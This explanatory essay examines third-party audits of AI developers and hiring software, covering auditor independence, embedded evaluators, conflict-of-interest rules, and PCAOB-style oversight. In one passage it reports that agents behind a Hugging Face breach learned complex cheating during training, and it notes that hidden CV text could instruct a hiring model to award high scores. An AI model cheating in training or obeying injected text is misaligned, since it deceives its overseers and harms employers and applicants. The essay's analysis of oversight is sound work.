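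A better plan would be to back-check individual tests. If an audit of a frontier model includes a hundred tests and checks of company claims, a second team could repeat twenty of them, without the first team knowing in advance which ones. Over a few years, this would produce enough comparisons to show whether an auditor tends to err in the company's favour.

A central pool is also weaker when there are few developers. The pool in Gujarat did not depend on any single plant, but if six developers contribute equally to a voluntary fund, any one of them can remove a sixth of its income by leaving. Random assignment is also harder when there are few qualified auditors, because the auditor selected may have worked for a competitor last year. The developer would have good grounds to object, but it could easily use the same grounds as a pretext for rejecting an auditor for bad reasons.

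The back-checks in Gujarat measured a physical fact, so someone with the right equipment could return to the same chimney and get much the same reading. An AI developer may have changed the model in the meantime, so it would have to keep a frozen copy for the second team. Even with that copy, two teams can agree on how often a filter blocked a fixed set of requests and still disagree about whether the filter is adequate. If an auditor's pay depends on matching the second team, the safe course is to give whatever answer most auditors would give, which is a poor way to find an unfamiliar danger. Pay for accuracy therefore suits countable results, but judgements need some other check, such as a published explanation that other experts can criticise.

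The effect on pollution also depended on the regulator's power to fine or close plants. In Illinois, where a critical audit report does not by itself lead to a fine, more honest reporting might have less effect than it did in Gujarat.

The experiment is much easier to copy in Osterby's part of the market, hiring software, than at the six companies that attract most of the attention. Many companies sell hiring software, their auditors produce numerical results, and a second firm can recompute a selection ratio from the same logs in an afternoon. A labour agency could assign auditors at random, set a flat fee and recheck one result in five.

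### Who chooses, pays, dismisses and publishes

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from September 2026, lists other proposals, ranging from audits of particular uses to a government body that would approve systems before release. It warns that a badly designed scheme could overlook the most consequential sources of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or "do more to protect AI companies than people". All three dangers depend partly on who appoints the auditor, because whoever does so usually also decides what the auditor examines.

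| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | Who can dismiss | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditee-pays market | The company | The company | The company, by not renewing | The company, unless the contract gives the auditor the right |
| Licensed IVOs, as in the FRONTIER Act | The company, among licence holders | The company | The company may be able to switch; the government can end the licence | The IVO reports to the government and the company |
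| Pooled fund | The fund, by lot or by rating | Companies, through a levy | The fund | The auditor or the fund, as its rules provide |
| Industry standards body | The body | Member companies, through fees | The body, under a public supervisor | The body |
| Government institute | The government | Taxpayers | Ministers or the legislature | The institute, within secrecy rules and its agreements with companies |
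| Embedded evaluators, as of late 2026 | The company | The company, or the evaluator's donors | The company | The evaluator, after the company has made redactions |

The auditee-pays market has the great advantage of already existing. It needs no new law or institution, and it can grow with demand. Where buyers can tell auditors apart, a firm known for being strict can charge more, because its approval is worth more to the client. AI auditing is not yet at that stage. An employer comparing two hiring tools, each with a clean report from an unknown firm, cannot tell which firm was stricter, so Osterby gains nothing by paying for the stricter one.

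Under licensing, an auditor can lose its licence as well as its client. The FRONTIER Act's provision for revoking an IVO's licence is a serious threat on paper, as decertification was in Gujarat, but such a threat has force only if there is a real chance that someone will discover the auditor's error. A government that has licensed only three IVOs will also hesitate to close one, since the developers that IVO serves would have nowhere to go. Each developer would still choose and pay its own IVO, so it could shop among the three.

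A pooled fund removes that choice and comes closest to what worked in Gujarat. Anthropic, which would have to pay, supports the idea. When it announced the Accenture deal, it acknowledged that the money ought to come from a pool or a government. Stanciuc reports that it would pay directly because neither source existed yet. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic has also proposed requiring developers above a threshold to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, with a system of ratings and assignments to prevent "evaluator shopping".

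Such a fund would shift the pressure that used to fall on auditors to the fund's administrator. The levy should be compulsory, or a company that dislikes a report can stop contributing. If the ratings depend on what developers think of their evaluators, evaluators will again have a reason to please the companies they audit.

#### An industry standards body, and the charge of entrenchment

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry standards body modeled on US financial self-regulation. The leading example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit body that writes rules for stockbroking firms, examines them with its own staff, and can fine or expel them. The firms fund it through fees, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

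The main advantages of an industry body for AI are speed and skill. It can pay salaries that governments rarely match, and it can change a test within weeks when a new model makes the test useless. Its members also have a selfish reason to want it to be strict, since one company's disaster would bring harsher laws for all of them. But FINRA has roughly 3,000 member firms and doesn't depend on any single firm's fees. A body for frontier developers might have only six members, so two that objected to a finding would make up a third of its membership.

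Critics of industry-backed schemes also worry that the schemes put companies left outside them at a disadvantage. Large firms that help write a standard can write one they already meet, and an audit takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. A $5 million audit would take 0.01% of revenue for a developer with $50 billion, but 10% for one with $50 million.

That second figure overstates the burden. The lower tier of the FRONTIER Act would cover a company with revenue just over $50 million only if it had also spent $1 billion on AI in three years. $5 million is about 1.5% of the average annual spending over that period. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has repeatedly argued that regulation should reduce the hurdles for smaller companies not working at the frontier, according to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Such thresholds address most of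 the complaint about cost.

They do not resolve the complaint about who writes the rules. The standard will apply to a startup now below the threshold once it becomes a serious competitor, and by then its rivals will have had years to shape that standard. Auditors face the same problem, since few evaluators could match a billion-dollar commitment like Accenture's. A standards body would be easier to trust if people from outside the member companies held most of the votes on its rules and it published its tests wherever that was safe.

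#### Government institutes

A government institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, is more independent of AI companies than an auditor under any private arrangement, because it has no clients and doesn't depend on fees. It can also use classified information, which matters when assessing whether a model would help somebody build a weapon.

Taxpayers bear the costs, and an institute that does all the work itself gives private evaluators little chance to develop. Nor is an institute independent of its own government. Ministers who want AI investment, or whose departments already use a company's models, may not welcome a finding that those models are unsafe. Like any other evaluator, the institute has to ask for access unless a law compels the company to grant it. It would also naturally focus on national security, so a job applicant whom Osterby's software has marked down for a career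 gap would probably wait a long time for its attention.

### Evaluators inside the company

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to the plan and called on governments to require it of other developers. By November, Amodei wanted any AI safety legislation to include embedded evaluators as one of five elements (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

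In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving this kind of access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish some safety information because it would help attackers or competitors, but outsiders can read it and publish their conclusions.

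OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, the evaluation group Apollo Research and the interpretability company Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approved of the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, which is a weaker commitment than Altman's pledge.

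The case for embedding evaluators inside AI companies is that outsiders used to arrive too late, usually testing only the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a developer may use a model internally long before then, and that some of the worst failures could happen in that period. Risk also depends on things that no test of the model can reveal, such as whether the company's monitoring covers all its internal uses and what staff do when an alarm goes off. Apollo holds that testing a final version could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest here, as it is working to become an embedded evaluator itself, but its reasoning holds up because an evaluator who sees only the finished model cannot report on how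 the company used earlier versions.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic cannot revoke. The essay quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and that METR as an organisation would probably have to withdraw if its staff had to meet the same standard.

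Other groups are in the same position as METR. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a revolving door between AI companies, evaluators and the charities that fund them. Many of those charities belong to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in catastrophic risks from AI. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that the movement's critics have attacked some evaluators for being close to it. The same ties can therefore make an evaluator look too friendly to AI companies to some readers and too alarmed about their products to others. Disclosing the ties helps both groups of readers more than denying them would.

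METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which appeared three weeks after the embedding announcement, gives some evidence about how the arrangement performs. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could speed up other developers. METR had secured the right to disclose these redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic therefore had no veto over METR's main conclusions, but readers still have to accept them largely on METR's word, which makes METR's independence more important.

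Apollo's argument is about where evaluators work, while Gyges's is about who can remove them. These are separate questions, as Amodei's own precedent shows. Supervisors sometimes work among a bank's employees, but a public authority places them there and the bank cannot remove them. Nuclear regulators place resident inspectors at power plants in the same way. An embedded team appointed by a pooled fund or a public body, for a term the company could not shorten, would see as much as METR does and have less to lose. Its members would still need to rotate, since people who share an office for years tend to become colleagues.

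Independence alone would not make such a team effective. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

### Terms that protect the auditor's independence

Much of this needs legislation, but a good contract can remove some of the pressure now. Brundage and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms of engagement and cooling-off periods. On the day Anthropic announced the Accenture deal, the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, published a list of minimum conditions signed by more than 100 people. Many signatories work for evaluators that stand to gain from the business, but the conditions are demanding. Most would suit an audit of Osterby just as well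 as one of Anthropic.

*Appointment.* Osterby's customers could choose the auditor together. Ten employers could each put $20,000 into a joint account, agree on five qualified firms, draw one by lot, and make acceptance of that firm a condition of all ten contracts. The joint account and the random draw would copy two of the four changes made in Gujarat. If Osterby has to choose the auditor itself, the contract can require it to name every firm it approached and hand over any preliminary opinion it received. Standard terms also help, because a company has less reason to shop around when every firm offers the same audit.

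The fee should be a fixed sum, with payment dates that do not depend on the findings. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) would rule out any payment or other reward that depends on them. A 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general and credit-rating agencies is a precedent, since it required payment for ratings up front. The fee must also cover the work. At $1,500 a day, $15,000 buys ten days, which is too short for an audit plan that lists 500 log entries, a dozen interviews and a round of testing.

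The Forum's conditions exclude evaluators that have "other significant commercial business" with the developer. On an ordinary reading, this would exclude Accenture from evaluating Anthropic. The parties could dispute what counts as "significant", so a contract should set a numerical limit, such as 2% of the auditor's revenue over the past three years.

AEF-1, the Forum's standard for independent evaluations, is long but leaves gaps in the disclosure of interests. Its checklist covers only evaluation staff who *simultaneously* work for the developer or a direct competitor, so it misses people who recently left such a job or hope to start one soon. Bak-Coleman notes from METR's own disclosures that one evaluator in its assessment of Anthropic had been in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the checklist answer was still "No". METR disclosed the talks although the checklist didn't require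 it, but other evaluators might not.

The scientific journal *PNAS* asks its authors to disclose conflicts of interest from the previous 48 months, and an audit contract could use the same period. The contract should also cover job offers, close relatives, investments held by the auditor's main donors, and ties to the audited company's competitors. For example, Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not bar Goodfire from the work because of the stake alone.

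Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods in both directions, so that nobody moves straight from a developer to auditing it, or from auditing it to a job there. But the people who best understand a frontier developer have often just left one. American heart specialists use a workable compromise when they write clinical guidelines. A panel member with a tie to a relevant company, including a competitor of the product's maker, may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations affected. Similarly, a former OpenAI engineer could explain to an audit team how training runs work, while colleagues who haven't worked there decide on the findings.

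A single term of, say, three years, with no renewal, means the auditor cannot lose next year's contract by reporting a fault. The company should be able to end the term early only for stated causes, and the auditor should be free to tell readers why it left. The auditor may still be tempted to go easy on the company, because it will want other clients in the same industry, and they will have heard how the last audit went. Gujarat's limit on consecutive years of auditing did not remove this temptation.

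*Publication.* The auditor should control the text. The company can have a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to correct errors of fact and request redactions on listed grounds such as security, personal privacy and trade secrets. The auditor should mark each redaction in the report and state whether any conclusion depends on the missing material, as METR was able to do. If a conclusion does, an employer can ask to read the redacted material under a confidentiality agreement before renewing Osterby's contract.

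*Retaliation.* The Forum's conditions include reasonable protection against retaliatory lawsuits and funding that continues when the findings are unflattering. An embedded team's access needs the same protection as its funding. The contract should set the date when access ends and let the company withdraw it earlier only for a security breach. An outside arbitrator should decide whether a breach occurred.

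## Finding competent auditors and checking their work

An auditor that Osterby cannot choose, dismiss or censor may still be incompetent. Suppose the ten employers draw lots and get a firm that has audited company accounts for forty years but has never tested a language model. The contract protects the firm from pressure, but it may accept a worthless test because nobody on its team knows enough to see that the test is worthless.

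### The skills an audit team needs

An audit of Osterby's software needs at least five kinds of specialist:

- A model evaluator designs the pairs of applications that differ only in a career gap, decides how many pairs are enough, and allows for the fact that the model may score the same application differently on two runs.
- A security specialist finds out whether anyone could have altered the logs, and whether an applicant can hide text in a CV that tells the model to award a high score.
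- A recruiter knows how far down the ranked list employers read, and so where an unfair ranking does its damage.
- An employment lawyer knows which groups the law protects and which measures of discrimination a court would accept.
- Someone trained in auditing plans the work, draws the samples, doubts what the client says, and keeps notes that a second auditor could follow.

For *Going pro?* (2025), Groves, Winecoff and Bogen interviewed 15 people who work in or around AI assurance. The interviewees broadly agreed that the core skills are technical knowledge, law and risk management, and they preferred a team of specialists to a group of generalists. But the specialists have to understand each other. The lawyer must help turn "no discrimination" into something the evaluator can measure, and the evaluator must explain what the resulting number does not measure.

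Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, proposes a stricter test in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026). He argues that an audit team should mirror the development team role for role, because it can't audit a role it lacks. This is a good rule for the roles an audit covers, but it isn't sufficient. Osterby's developers may never have worked with an employment lawyer, and an audit team that mirrored them wouldn't include one either.

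Large accounting firms and AI evaluation groups are the obvious candidates, but neither has all the necessary skills. Accounting firms know how to audit an organisation against its stated controls, which is what the Illinois Act requires, and they can hire engineers. According to Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, the firms' difficulty is fitting the engineers' expertise into an audit method that meets professional standards. AI evaluation groups have the technical skill to test models, but they do not usually certify compliance. An accountant might confirm that a manager signed off every safety test, yet miss that the test questions were in the model's training data. An AI researcher would be more likely to suspect that, but might not check whether the company tested the version it sells.

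Skill with one kind of AI may not carry over to another. One practitioner whom Groves and colleagues interviewed works on agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, and said the methods for evaluating them are "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. Anyone hiring an audit firm should therefore ask what kinds of system it has audited, as well as how many.

### A lead auditor with specialist subcontractors

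Few firms employ all five specialists, so a lead auditor can hire the missing ones. The lead divides the criteria into questions, gives each to someone who can answer it, and says what evidence the answer needs. When the specialists report, the lead reads their working papers, sends back weak work, settles contradictions and signs one conclusion. Similarly, when an American accounting firm audits a multinational company, its foreign affiliates carry out part of the audit and the American firm signs the report.

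The arrangement fails if the lead only combines the reports without comparing their findings. Suppose the model evaluator finds that Osterby's model ignores career gaps whenever it is instructed to. The security specialist finds that employers can edit those instructions, as the manual permits. The lawyer advises that marking people down for career gaps would probably discriminate against women, but that the software is fine as long as the model ignores the gaps. All three are right, but nobody reports that an employer who has deleted the instruction is probably breaking the law, because nobody had the job of comparing the three findings.

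Judging whether a whole system is safe from tests of its parts is hard, even for an auditor whose job it is. Shea Brown, who founded the auditing firm BABL AI, explains in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that auditors of AI agents often have to test small components one at a time and then decide whether the whole system is probably safe. If no auditor makes that judgement, the reader of the audit has to make it, despite knowing the least about the system.

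The lead auditor doesn't need to be able to build a test, but must know enough to ask why the evaluator used 200 pairs of applications instead of 2,000. An audit contract should name the person who signs the combined opinion, let that person reject a specialist's work, and apply the same conflict-of-interest rules to subcontractors. Signing for everyone's work also carries a risk. Fathom, which advocates for independent assurance, reports that liability is almost entirely unresolved when a system passes an evaluation and later causes harm. This gives firms a reason to sell separate opinions instead of a combined one. Brown would like insurers to offer cover designed for AI auditors.

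### The supply of auditors

In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government counted 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market. The sector employs an estimated 12,500 people and contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. The government thinks the contribution could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fall, which would require growth of about 30% a year.

These figures make outside auditors look more plentiful than they are. The market includes companies that sell assurance software, and according to the roadmap, third-party assurance firms are a relatively small part of it. Groves and colleagues put the number of specialised AI assurance companies at around 80.

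The government also worked with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, to find out what AI auditors need to know. They found that auditors must be able to judge a system's effects on society as well as its technical compliance. Newcomers have no clear way into the work, and assurance firms rely on training their own auditors because relevant courses are expensive and few have much practical use.

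In response, the government promised to convene a consortium that would spend its first year on groundwork, including a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a list of the information auditors need from their clients. A certificate or professional register could follow, perhaps starting with auditors. The government also set aside £11 million for new assurance methods. Starting with the groundwork is sensible, but the plan will not produce many experienced auditors quickly.

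Malackowski and Malackowski make the bluntest complaint about the supply of auditors, that the Illinois Act "describes a profession that does not exist". The Act requires demonstrated competence, including experience with people who have technical expertise in frontier-model safety, but it creates no licence, examination or disciplinary board. They founded an AI assurance company, so they would gain from the institutions they call for, but they describe the gap accurately. People do audit AI systems for a living, but Illinois has no system for showing a stranger which ones are good or for stopping bad ones from practising. Brown has seen the same problem among clients, who "can't really tell who's legitimate". Large companies tend to call one of a few well-known names.

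The shortage of auditors differs across the market. Illinois needs a few excellent teams to audit a few very large developers, which want to hire the same people. Auditing hiring software takes many more people, but much of the work is routine, so a good training course could help more there.

### Did the mandates come too early?

In 2024 BSA, a trade association for software companies, argued that governments should not yet require outside AI audits. Its paper *Enhancing AI Accountability* said that auditing lacked comprehensive standards, a system for governing auditors' conduct, and enough people, test data and computing power. It also said that audits would expose trade secrets and personal data to outsiders and burden small companies. BSA preferred internal impact assessments, which a regulator could demand during an investigation. BSA's members had an interest in avoiding outside audits,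 but a US government agency that favoured such audits for high-risk uses had also conceded that internal evaluations were more mature.

Some of this has changed. ISO published the final version of ISO/IEC 42006 in 2025. BSA had described the draft as a standard for conducting AI audits, but it applies more narrowly, to bodies that certify AI management systems. Independent evaluators now have their own standard, AEF-1, and several of them work inside frontier developers. Legislators have moved from asking companies to describe their safety work to asking outsiders to check it. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares the Illinois audit with similar duties in the EU's Digital Services Act and a South Carolina code on products for children. But there is still no accepted method for auditing a frontier developer's safety framework, and no public body inspects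 the auditors' work.

Three technology trade groups therefore repeated the argument against the Illinois bill in 2026, while Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, called the objection weak because the audit duty starts only in 2028, which leaves time to prepare. That answer is fair for Illinois but doesn't work for the White House accord, which gives its signatories no such delay.

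The history of financial auditing gives some support to both sides. Congress passed the laws behind today's company audits in 1933 and 1934, but did not create a public body to inspect the auditors until 2002. If Congress had waited for inspectors before requiring audits, investors would have gone without required audits for almost seventy years. But Congress acted in 2002 because Enron and WorldCom had collapsed after auditors approved their accounts. This history makes BSA's second shortage, of oversight for the auditors, the most worrying.

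A mandate can also help create the supply of auditors it needs. The practitioners Groves and colleagues interviewed overwhelmingly named regulation and market demand as the main forces that would make AI assurance a profession. Firms have little reason to train people for audits that nobody has to buy. A legal duty with a delayed start gives them a reason, provided somebody uses the delay to write the missing audit methods, and it is unclear who will do that in Illinois.

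### What a credential proves

An employer choosing an auditor for Osterby will meet several kinds of credential, and each tests something different.

| Credential | What somebody checks | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Personal certificate | Whether a person completed a course or passed an examination | That the syllabus matches the work and is still current |
| Certified audit process | Whether one method, such as a bias test, follows a standard | That the standard is sound and suits the system |
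| Accreditation of a firm | Whether the firm can do a named kind of work competently, impartially and consistently | That the accreditor can judge AI expertise, and that the firm will send its able people |
| Accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006 | Whether a certifier is fit to audit companies' systems for managing AI | That good management leads to safe products |
| State registration, as in California | Whether the auditor has enrolled and met any conditions | That somebody verifies the entries and removes bad auditors |

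BABL AI, the non-profit ForHumanity and the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors all train AI auditors. Nearly everyone Groves and colleagues interviewed saw some benefit in credentials, but they disagreed on who should issue them, and many proposed their own organisations. One interviewee said that some certificates "just look nice" while others imply real ability, and that it is hard to tell which are which. Experienced auditors can find work without a certificate, so having one might even come to mark someone as a beginner. A general certificate could also do harm if someone who has only audited shopping assistants takes it as proof that they can clear a medical system. Groves and colleagues recommend separate tracks for different specialisms, which would reduce that risk.

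Certifying a process has the opposite weakness, because it can lock in a method while the technology changes. The UK roadmap cites the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, where approval took six months to a year on average and the cost deterred many firms. An AI auditor who waited that long might receive approval for a test of models that are no longer sold.

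Accreditation adds an outside check on the firm. A certifier that passes everyone risks losing its accreditation as well as its reputation. ISO/IEC 42006 gives accreditors AI-specific requirements on top of the general rules for bodies that certify management systems. Besides checking the firm, Osterby's customers should ask for evidence of who will do each of the five jobs and which similar systems those people have examined.

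### How American accountants are themselves audited

These credentials concern an auditor's ability, so someone must also examine finished audits to check the work itself. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) does this for the accountants who audit listed companies. Congress established the board as a non-profit corporation, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. These auditors must register with the board, which writes their professional standards, inspects their work and can discipline them. Penalties in its auditing cases came to $17.6 million in 2025, half the 2024 total, according to JD Supra's *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*.

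The board inspects a firm every year if it audits more than 100 listed companies, and generally at least every three years if it audits fewer. PCAOB's *Basics of Inspections* explains that inspectors choose most audits because they look risky and the rest at random, and that the firm has no say in the choice. Inspectors read the working papers for selected parts of each audit and interview the people who did the work. If something seems wrong, they discuss it with the firm, describe it in writing and consider the firm's reply before the board decides whether to publish the finding. They also review the firm's quality controls, and may check how an American lead firm supervised work done by its foreign affiliates.

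The most serious published finding, a "Part I.A deficiency", means that the auditor signed an opinion without enough suitable evidence to support it. The company's accounts may still be correct. If Osterby's auditor looked at three log entries and then declared that the software strips names from every application, the audit would be deficient in this sense even if the declaration were true.

*Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the share of inspected audits with such a deficiency at the six largest firms. The first four are known as the Big Four.

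| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

These percentages do not describe all of a firm's audits, because inspectors look for likely problems when choosing which audits to inspect. In 2025, they inspected 312 of the six firms' audits and found 39 deficient. Only one of the 312 led a company to correct its published accounts, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026). The Center, which represents the audit profession, offers this figure as reassurance, but the figure doesn't prove that the other accounts were right. A company corrects an error only after somebody finds it, and inspectors see the auditor's files and the company's public disclosures but have no direct access to its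 books.

The sudden improvement is also hard to interpret. The combined rate for the Big Four rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022, stayed there in 2023, and then fell to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. EY credits its result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for twelve years, suspects that the inspectors' findings may have been softened before publication. The SEC had replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget. The four firms' reports had all carried the same date the year before, but this time their dates were spread over nine weeks, which might mean that some firms had successfully challenged draft findings. Kramer estimates a 1 in 6,000 chance that luck alone explains EY's improvement, but admits that the rest is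 speculation.

A calculation of that kind rules out luck but not a change in which audits the inspectors chose. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that regulators around the world have found problems in more listed-company audits since 2022, but their inspections differ from the American ones, so this evidence does not settle the matter either. A falling deficiency rate alone cannot show whether auditors have improved or inspectors have become more lenient.

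### A similar board for AI audits

In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024), Manheim, Martin and colleagues propose a standing body that would write and keep revising the methods for AI audits. They argue that a fixed standard soon goes out of date. In less than a year, for example, ChatGPT changed its underlying model, learned to read images and began to generate them. In early 2023, outside programmers released AutoGPT, software that made a text-only model pursue multi-step plans, a use that earlier audits of the model had not tested. The board would therefore have auditors examine how a company develops its systems and how seriously its staff take safety, as well as the finished model.

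Manheim and colleagues go further and call creating standards without such a board "actively harmful", because inconsistent and outdated standards multiply. Some practitioners in *Going pro?* thought that an imperfect standard at least gets companies started, while others feared that it would reduce audits to a ritual. Constant revision also causes problems, since a company needs to know which rules applied on a given date, and readers need to compare this year's result with last year's. Numbered versions with fixed starting dates would help with both.

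A standards board might not find out whether auditors follow its methods. Checking that would require a body more like the PCAOB, with the power to see working papers and suspend auditors. BSA itself suggested that legislators who want mandatory AI audits should look to such frameworks for the parts they need. With only a few frontier audits a year, inspectors could examine all of them rather than a sample.

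An AI audit board shouldn't copy the PCAOB exactly, though. PCAOB inspectors mostly read files, while the back-checkers in Gujarat repeated the measurements. An AI board could do both, which would make it much easier to tell whether a drop in reported problems came from better audits or more lenient inspections. The PCAOB must also keep its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes them within twelve months. An AI auditor with poor controls could approve several new models in that time, so the board should tell the auditor's clients and their regulators sooner.

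The board would be harder to staff than its accounting counterpart, the PCAOB. Kramer points out that the PCAOB's chair and the SEC's chief accountant both used to work for EY, and asks whether they recused themselves from decisions about the firm. Far fewer people can inspect a frontier AI audit, and many of them will have worked for the auditor, the developer or both. The board would also need funding that a hostile government could not easily withdraw. In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, which survived because the Senate removed the provision.

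Osterby's customers could arrange a small version of this themselves by setting aside a tenth of their $200,000 for a second firm. At $1,500 a day, that would pay for about thirteen days of reading the first firm's working papers and back-checking a few of its tests.

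## Setting the scope, the criteria and the level of assurance

The ten employers now have an independent auditor, a team with the right skills and a second firm to check the work, but all of these people will answer only the questions in the contract. If the contract covers only whether the software treats men and women alike, nobody has to check how it treats applicants over 50. The coverage objection is that the report can then be accurate even though the software marks those applicants down.

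According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach agreed a scope with OpenAI that excluded how the agents' behaviour arose during training. OpenAI's own analysis found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model responsible, and that training then reinforced it. The investigators reconstructed the agents' message board from roughly 1,300 transcripts, but because of the exclusion, readers must rely on OpenAI's account of where the behaviour came from.

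A contract should set the scope of the audit before work starts by listing the systems, risks, places and period it covers. It should also name the criteria and the level of assurance, which is a stated degree of confidence in the conclusion, based on the auditor's access and effort.

### Model, system, use or company

Osterby's auditor could examine any of four things:

- A *model* audit tests the supplier's language model by itself. It can show whether the model scores two identical CVs differently when one has a woman's name, but Osterby's instructions might correct that fault or make it worse.
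- A *system* audit tests the software that employers log in to, with its instructions, filters and ranked list.
- A *use* audit follows the software into one workplace, such as a warehouse where the recruiter never scrolls past the first twenty names.
- A *company* audit examines how Osterby works across all its products, including who approves a change and what happens after a complaint.

Models get most of the attention, partly because they are the easiest of the four to test. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* cites a count of responsible AI measures: over 57% covered the model and only 3% covered the full system.

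Brundage and colleagues propose that audits of frontier developers take the whole company as their main unit. The lead auditor would examine models and systems, governance, and computing hardware. Hardware is included because computing power that a company cannot account for may indicate an undisclosed training run. Their list of risks covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and harms from interacting with AI, such as emotional dependence. When they checked the list against the latest 300 entries in a public database of AI incidents, it covered all of them except minor cases and those that did not involve frontier AI. The list leaves out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills that they hand over to machines.

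Even this broad scope leaves out whether a company's staff understand the systems they are building. None of the audit schemes surveyed in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) would examine this. Osterby has a small version of the same problem if the engineer who wrote the instruction about career gaps has left and nobody else knows why it is there.

The employers buy one product for one purpose, so they need an audit of the system and its use, not of the whole company. The audit also needs to cover enough about the company for them to know how the software changes between audits.

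### Law, standard or promise

An auditor needs a criterion to judge whether a shortlist ratio of 0.75 is acceptable. Suppose Osterby's fairness policy promises to test every version for sex discrimination and to withdraw any version with a ratio below 0.6. If the auditor confirms that Osterby ran every test and that no version fell below 0.6, Osterby has met its own criterion, and a newspaper could truthfully report that it passed an independent fairness audit.

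The same software fails the 80% test. If half of the 120,000 applications a year come from women, and the women are as well qualified as the men, 9,000 of the women's applications reach the shortlist instead of the 12,000 that would at the men's rate. The auditor has made no mistake, but the shortfall of 3,000 does not count against Osterby, because Osterby's policy permits it.

Frontier developers' promises can be just as weak. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, grades the developers' safety work. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges Google DeepMind to make its safety thresholds measurable and to reverse its "backsliding" on commitments to pause. The Institute also found it unclear which body at the company could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

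A company can also break a cautious promise without causing much danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold Anthropic had set for itself. A report that included only the first point would have reassured readers too much, and one that included only the second would have alarmed them unduly.

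Auditors should judge the company against the law, technical standards and its own promises, and report each result separately. The company can't rewrite the law, but the law may be vague or may not cover the harm in question. A technical standard allows comparison between companies, though it may cover only how they are managed. Promises are usually the most specific and describe what customers paid for. If Osterby's report said "complies with its own policy; fails the 80% test", employers could understand it without an expert.

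### Four ways a correct finding can mislead

An auditor can choose demanding criteria, apply them correctly to one part of a company and still give readers a false picture of the rest. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error" and describe four forms of it.

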